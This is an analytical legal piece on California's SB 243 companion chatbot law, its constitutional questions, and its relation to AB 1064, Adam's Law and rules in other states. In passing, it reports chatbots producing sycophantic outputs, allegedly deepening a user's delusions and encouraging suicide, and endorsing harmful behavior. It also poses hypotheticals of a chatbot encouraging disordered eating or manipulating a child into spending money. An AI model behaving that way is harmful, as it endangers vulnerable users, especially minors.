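In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general sent AI companies a letter warning that "sycophantic and delusional" outputs might violate consumer protection laws, according to Kelley Drye's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny*. The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that in February 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta was expanding his office's AI expertise and investigating xAI. There appear to be no reports that Bonta has used SB 243 against an operator.

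### The First Amendment dispute

The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued in 2025 that three parts of the bill violated the First Amendment. It thought courts would apply strict scrutiny to two of them, which would require the state to show that the rules were narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

- **The ban on unpredictable rewards.** The group argued that the state had not shown that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify restricting what all users, including adults, could experience. Legislators removed this ban in September 2025.
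- **The suicide and self-harm protocol.** The group accepted that the state probably had a compelling interest in preventing suicide, but considered the requirement too vague. The protocol is still in the law.
- **The warning that chatbots may not suit some minors.** The group called it overbroad. This warning also remains.

The September amendments may have strengthened the objection to the protocol. The July text required a protocol for responding to users who expressed suicidal thoughts. The final text requires one to prevent the chatbot from producing suicide and self-harm content, which is closer to a direct restriction on what a chatbot can say.

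The annual reports raise a different problem, because they compel companies to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for California blocked key parts of a state law that required social media platforms to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court applied strict scrutiny and found the state could have pursued its aims in less burdensome ways. Assembly Judiciary Committee staff warned in July 2025 that SB 243's reports might raise similar questions, since they required companies to identify and count a particular kind of speech. But they thought the bill was easier to defend, because it required less and concerned suicide risk rather than political opinion.

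Padilla told the committee that he was interested in narrowing the reporting section, which probably explains why the final law has operators count their own referrals instead of their users' statements. That change reduced one constitutional risk. But the amendment may have added another by requiring operators to describe their protocols for detecting suicidal ideation and restricting chatbots' responses, because those descriptions resemble the moderation policies in *X Corp.* more closely than the counts in the July version did.

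The notice that a chatbot is not human is probably the easiest of these provisions to defend. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can require a business to disclose accurate, uncontroversial facts if the disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial state interest. Committee staff expected the July version, which required notices to every user every three hours, to pass that test, and the final version is less burdensome. The warning about minors is harder to defend as an uncontroversial fact because it involves a judgment about who should use the product.

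The Garcia case produced an early ruling on whether the First Amendment protects chatbots. In May 2025 the judge rejected Character.AI's free speech defense and let the case continue on a product liability theory. The ruling doesn't bind California courts, and no appeals court reviewed it because the case later settled.

Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took a similar position in July 2026, arguing that a chatbot generates its replies rather than passing on a message that a person wrote. They cited a concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that constitutional protection may weaken as an AI system acts more independently. Staff acknowledged that courts had only begun to consider the issue. They also cited scholars who think a model's output may be protected when people carefully craft it to express their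 own views.

That exception could matter for Character.AI, whose users write many of its characters. The argument about independent AI also does little to help the state defend the reports and notices, because those require the company itself to speak. If a court struck down one provision, the rest of SB 243 could remain in effect, because the law allows courts to separate its parts.

There appear to be no reports of a constitutional challenge to SB 243, but technology companies are fighting two related California laws. The trade group NetChoice wants a federal court to strike down mental health warning labels for social media, arguing that they force platforms to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government (Law360, *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*). Assembly Bill 56 requires the labels (Bilyk, 2026, *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’*). A ruling for NetChoice would make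 SB 243's warning about minors more vulnerable, although that warning is milder and doesn't mention mental health.

Lecher (2026) reported on 6 November, in *California's new teen social media law challenged in court*, that Meta, TikTok and Google have also challenged a ban on addictive social media features for children that takes effect in January. That dispute is less likely to affect SB 243 because legislators dropped the bill's provision on unpredictable rewards.

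### Evidence from the first eleven months

Industry groups have argued that it is too early to judge the law. On 13 January 2026, less than two weeks after it took effect, the Senate Judiciary Committee considered SB 300, Padilla's proposal to strengthen SB 243's rules on sexual content for minors. A coalition that included TechNet objected that nobody had yet been able to observe SB 243 in practice. TechNet made the same argument when it opposed Adam's Law that summer, writing that there was "no empirical record" of whether SB 243 worked.

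This described the evidence fairly but was a weaker argument for waiting. The first annual reports will arrive in July 2027 at the earliest, and they will not measure how often chatbots fail. Legislators who waited for them would still know little about whether the law had protected anyone.

Companies have described various safety measures, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed in July 2026. Besides the changes at OpenAI, Character.AI and Meta, it included these:

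- Google strengthened its content rules for teenagers who use Gemini and gave new users lessons on responsible AI use.
- Snap blocked drug-related keywords, added mental health resources and let parents restrict access to its My AI chatbot.
- xAI introduced a children's mode for Grok, with content filters and settings protected by a PIN.

The list is weak evidence of compliance with SB 243. Most of the changes apply only to minors, but the suicide and self-harm protocol must cover adults too. The committee also left Replika and Anthropic off the list and didn't compare the protocols that operators must publish, so the list doesn't show how those protocols differ or whether any of them is adequate.

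Tests of chatbots' behavior, such as those by Nepal and colleagues and by Liao and colleagues, provide better evidence, but they don't measure compliance either. Neither team checked whether an operator followed its own published protocol. A compliance test would need to check this in the consumer apps Californians use, and include users who only hint at suicidal thoughts.

Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced three suits against OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. It accuses the company of negligence. In another San Francisco case, a California man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. It is unclear whether any of these complaints relies on SB 243.

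Plaintiffs have good reasons to rely on older legal theories. A negligence or product liability claim can cover the chatbot's whole design and everything it told the user, while an SB 243 claim must rest on a specific violation. SB 243 also imposed no duties before 2026, and OpenAI could dispute whether it covers ChatGPT. Plaintiffs may still be able to use the law indirectly, by citing a chatbot's departures from the protocol on its operator's website as evidence of carelessness.

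## How SB 243 compares with AB 1064, Adam's Law and rules outside California

SB 243 requires operators to give notices and maintain safety procedures. AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed on the day he signed SB 243, would have banned some companion chatbots for minors. Adam's Law, passed in 2026, falls between the two. It lets companies offer companion chatbots to children but regulates how those chatbots behave.

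### AB 1064 and Newsom's veto

AB 1064 would have barred operators from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behavior. The final text, which appears in AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), lists six kinds:

- encouraging self-harm, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
- offering therapy without a licensed professional's supervision, or discouraging a child from seeking help
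- encouraging a child to harm others or break the law
- having erotic or sexually explicit interactions with a child
- putting validation of the user's beliefs or wishes ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety
- putting engagement ahead of any of these safeguards.

Suppose a chatbot gives every suicidal user a crisis referral but occasionally encourages a teenager to starve herself. The chatbot's operator could still comply fully with SB 243, which has no rule on disordered eating. AB 1064 would have barred the operator from offering the chatbot to any child if that behavior was foreseeable, even before anyone was hurt. The attorney general could have sought $25,000 per violation, and injured children could have sued for actual and punitive damages.

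The bill did not say how likely a behavior had to be to count as foreseeable. Developers know that language models sometimes give bad answers despite their safeguards, so on a strict reading few chatbots would have met the standard. The rule on validation would have been especially hard to meet. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later cited a Stanford study in which AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often than human answers did.

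Common Sense Media sponsored AB 1064. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1064* (2025) lists 23 supporters, including associations of pediatricians and child psychiatrists, and six opponents, among them TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce. OpenAI's lobbyists also opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*. The Senate passed the bill 31 to 6, and the Assembly gave it final approval 60 to 8.

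CCIA's coalition argued that companies could comply only by excluding everyone under 18. It gave the example of weight-loss tips, which might help most users but encourage disordered eating in someone whose condition the chatbot had no information about. It also asked whether a chatbot would have to tell a seven-year-old the truth about Santa Claus.

In his message vetoing AB 1064, reprinted in the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), Newsom wrote that the bill's restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots. He thought teenagers needed to learn to use AI safely, and he promised to work on a new bill that would build on SB 243.

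His concern was reasonable for chatbots that met the bill's definition, but that definition was narrower than SB 243's. It covered only chatbots that remembered past interactions, asked unprompted questions about emotions and sustained a dialogue about personal matters. A company could have offered minors a version without one of these features. A homework tutor or translation tool would rarely have all three, so the bill would probably not have cut students off from AI in general. Cautious companies might still have excluded minors to avoid lawsuits.

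### The ballot measure

After the veto, Common Sense Media and OpenAI prepared rival ballot initiatives. CalMatters reported that OpenAI's largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's would have banned children from using some AI systems. Padilla accused OpenAI of trying to "hijack" SB 243. In his office's *Senator Padilla Condemns OpenAI Effort to Stifle Chatbot Protections*, he argued that writing the law's protections into the state constitution would make them very hard to strengthen.

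On 9 January 2026 the two organizations merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required age assurance, given parents more control and restricted simulated romance with children, according to Common Sense Media (2026).

Other child safety groups, including the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy and Tech Oversight California, objected. The two groups wrote to legislators that the measure protected children only from "severe harms", which it defined to exclude emotional distress caused by chatbots. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* also reported their concern that any later change would need a two-thirds vote of the Legislature. This was a serious drawback because the technology had changed so much in a year.

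The sponsors suspended the measure and turned to the Legislature. OpenAI funded a coalition to support this effort, and at least two groups left after learning that OpenAI was funding it. In March, Common Sense Media endorsed new legislation by Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks in its *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (2026).

### How Adam's Law passed with OpenAI's support

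The new bill drew on the suspended measure. Industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators reduced its compliance burden, and the American Innovators Network said it would cost startups disproportionately. Some child safety groups wanted it stricter.

OpenAI negotiated with the bill's authors. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reported that a year earlier, while Congress considered blocking state laws, OpenAI had supported the goal of a national approach to AI rules. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved" in the talks.

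Legislators amended the bill on Friday 28 August, three days before the final votes. One change narrowed families' right to sue, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, which cited Politico. Politico also reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had tried to speak to Governor Newsom that week. A person familiar with the matter denied that they spoke, and it is unclear whether OpenAI influenced the amendments.

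The final version of the bill removed the June version's punitive damages and requires audits every two years instead of every year. But it also strengthened some protections. For example, it turns push notifications off by default, whereas the June version limited them only at certain hours.

OpenAI endorsed the bill on 31 August. In *OpenAI supports California’s bill to advance youth AI safety*, O’Leary (2026), the company's vice president for global policy, praised it for preserving "responsible uses of ChatGPT's memory feature". OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens, with automatic protections for users under 18, less than two weeks earlier. The bill was probably easier for OpenAI to support because the company already had a product built around some of its requirements.

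The Senate approved the final text 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. Newsom signed it on 10 September.

### What Adam's Law adds to SB 243

Adam's Law uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. It exempts colleges that offer a chatbot only for education and employers that provide one only to staff. The table compares the two laws. The duties in its right-hand column begin on 1 July 2027 unless the table gives another date.

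| Subject | SB 243 | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the protections for minors | Users the operator knows are minors, until 31 December 2026 | Children identified through age assurance, or all users if the operator does not determine ages (from 1 January 2027) |
| Risk assessments | None | Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot |
| Time limits | None, only a break reminder every three hours for known minors, until 31 December 2026 | One hour per session and two hours a day by default |
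| Memory of past conversations | No rule | Off by default, with an exception for ages 16 and 17 |
| Suicide risk | Crisis referral | Crisis referral; if the threat is credible and imminent, also notice to a linked parent or direct access to a crisis line |
| Independent audits | None | First due by 1 January 2029 for existing chatbots, then every two years |
| Penalties that prosecutors can seek | None specified | Up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, or $15,000 if intentional (from 1 January 2027) |
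| Private lawsuits | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Actual damages, with no minimum award |

The biggest change in Adam's Law is to age assurance, which SB 243 does not require. The operator must determine users' ages or protect everyone as if they were children. When an operating system's age signal is not enough, for example because someone uses a chatbot in a web browser, the operator must meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law. Eichen and Leong explain that the attorney general's proposed rules under that law would not let companies simply ask users their age.

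Companies that exclude children avoid most of the other duties, but they must still determine users' ages and, from July 2027, publish a description of how they do so. Forlini therefore overstated the exemption when reporting that Anthropic had negotiated its way out of the law because it does not allow users under 18.

The time limits are defaults that only a parent can change. The daily limit applies to each operator separately and covers all of its chatbots together, so a teenager could spend two hours on ChatGPT and another two on Gemini. The memory rule is looser for users aged 16 and 17. An operator may leave memory on for them if it has effective controls to stop memory from weakening its safety measures.

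The law is also less strict on parental notice than some reports suggested. When there is a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the operator can either notify a linked parent or give the child direct access to a crisis line. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, wrote that operators would have to alert parents when a chatbot detected such a threat. If the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

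Adam's Law also lists 14 kinds of chatbot behavior that operators must take "reasonable measures" to prevent. They include simulating romantic interest in a child, encouraging a child to hide chatbot use and discouraging breaks, none of which SB 243 prohibits. Several resemble items on AB 1064's list, but AB 1064's test was whether a chatbot could foreseeably behave in a listed way. Under Adam's Law, the test is whether the operator made a reasonable effort to prevent the behavior, so a single bad answer would not necessarily break the law. This largely meets Newsom's objection, though it leaves courts to decide how much effort is reasonable.

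The law brings back independent audits, which legislators had removed from SB 243. The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. That exemption may cover many dedicated companion apps, even though Character.AI and Replika did worse than general-purpose chatbots in one of the safety tests described earlier.

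The text contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on whether AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors, takes effect by 1 January 2027. The version that applies without AB 1405 sets rules on auditors' independence and requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. The other version omits these requirements, presumably because AB 1405 would regulate auditors itself. Both versions have the same deadlines and exemption for smaller companies.

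### Penalties and lawsuits

If an operator left memory on for 2,000 children under 16 and a court counted one violation per child, the maximum penalty under Adam's Law would be $10 million for negligent violations and $30 million for intentional ones.

Families have a harder time suing under Adam's Law than under SB 243. SB 243 guarantees at least $1,000 per violation to an injured person who wins, while Adam's Law uses $1,000 as a threshold for suing over financial harm. If a chatbot persuaded a child to spend $600 to keep their "friendship" going, and the operator had taken no reasonable measures to prevent this, the family could not sue over that loss under Adam's Law. If the child had spent $1,400, the family could sue for the full amount. A claim for emotional harm under Adam's Law requires serious emotional distress.

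Families also cannot sue under Adam's Law over a missing risk assessment, a missing audit or the sale of a child's data, because only prosecutors can enforce those rules. Families can sue over targeted advertising in a chat, but only if the operator failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it and the child suffered actual harm. Adam's Law leaves SB 243's right to sue in place, so a child injured because an operator had no suicide and self-harm protocol could still seek SB 243's $1,000 minimum.

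### The gap from January to June 2027

Adam's Law deletes section 22602(c) of SB 243 on 1 January 2027 but delays most of the replacement duties until 1 July. For the 181 days in between, an operator that knows a user is 15 will owe that user less protection than it does now.

| Protection for a known minor | Until 31 December 2026 | 1 January to 30 June 2027 | From 1 July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
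| Notice that the chatbot is AI | Required | Required only if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person | Required, with periodic repetition |
| Breaks and time limits | Reminder every three hours | None | Usage reminders and default time limits |
| Measures against sexual content | Required | None under either law | Required, with a different and longer list |
| Crisis referral | Required | Required | Required, with extra steps for imminent threats |

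SB 243's requirement to warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors also remains in force throughout, as do general laws on negligence and child sexual abuse material.

The age assurance duty has no delayed start, so it applies from 1 January. An operator may therefore identify more of its young users just as its specific duties toward them lapse. An operator that treats everyone as a child will probably have nothing extra to do before July, because the protections it must extend to all users will not yet be in force.

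Neither the Legislature's digest nor the authors' press release explains the gap, which may have been a drafting mistake. The Assembly committee's summary of the June version mentions no deletion from SB 243, and TechNet was complaining at the time that the two laws overlapped. Legislators may have removed the older duties in response without giving the deletion the same July start date as the new rules.

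The practical effect may be small at companies that keep their existing safeguards. OpenAI has little reason to withdraw ChatGPT for Teens for six months, and Character.AI has barred minors from its chatbots. The risk is greater with apps that added protections only because SB 243 required them.

Padilla's SB 300 would also have amended section 22602. It would have prohibited platforms from producing sexually explicit material for children or facilitating its exchange (Bloomberg Government, *California Senate Approves Limits on AI-Generated Sexual Content*, 2026). The Senate passed it 38 to 0 in January, and an Assembly committee approved it 12 to 1 in July (LegiScan, *CA SB300*, 2026). But the Assembly moved it to the inactive file on 30 August, the day before the final votes on Adam's Law (CalMatters, *SB 300*, 2026). The Legislature cannot ordinarily pass bills after 31 August in the second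 year of a session, so SB 300 could no longer become law. Legislators may have thought Adam's Law made it unnecessary, but without it, nothing would replace SB 243's rule on sexual content before July.

### New York and Colorado

New York passed a companion chatbot law dealing with suicide and self-harm before California passed SB 243, although Padilla's office called SB 243 "first-in-the-nation". The New York law took effect on 5 November 2025, almost two months before SB 243. According to the California Legislature's analysis, legislators borrowed New York's definition of a companion chatbot for AB 1064. SB 243 has a stronger claim to being first among laws that combine suicide and self-harm safeguards with special duties toward minors and a private right of action.

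New York's definition requires the same three features as AB 1064's, so it probably covers fewer products than SB 243's. New York's duties are broader in one respect, because operators must remind every user, including adults, at least every three hours during a continuing interaction that the chatbot is not human. SB 243 had a similar rule until the September 2025 amendments. Both states require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, but New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

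Colorado's 2026 law goes further by requiring age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, whether or not it can act as a companion, according to Eichen and Leong. Based on draft Colorado regulations from August 2026, they expect largely the same methods to satisfy both Colorado's law and Adam's Law. Many other states' chatbot laws are closer to SB 243 on this point, because they protect minors only when an operator knows, or has reason to know, a user's age.

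### Federal action

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The orders are part of an inquiry and do not accuse the companies of breaking the law. The inquiry could reveal more about safety testing than SB 243's annual reports will, but it gives users no new rights.

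In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. As introduced, it would ban AI companions for minors, require age verification and make chatbots disclose that they are not human. The bill is stricter than SB 243 and Adam's Law, and closer to the outright ban that Newsom feared AB 1064 could lead to. When O'Leary endorsed Adam's Law at the end of August 2026, she cited "the absence of federal action" as a reason for California to set its own standard.

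Congress could also override state rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a national framework to override many of them. Under the order, the framework should not override lawful state protections for children. That exception would help Adam's Law more than SB 243, since many of SB 243's remaining duties protect adults too. The exception applies only to the proposal for Congress and does not expressly stop the task force from suing over a child safety law.
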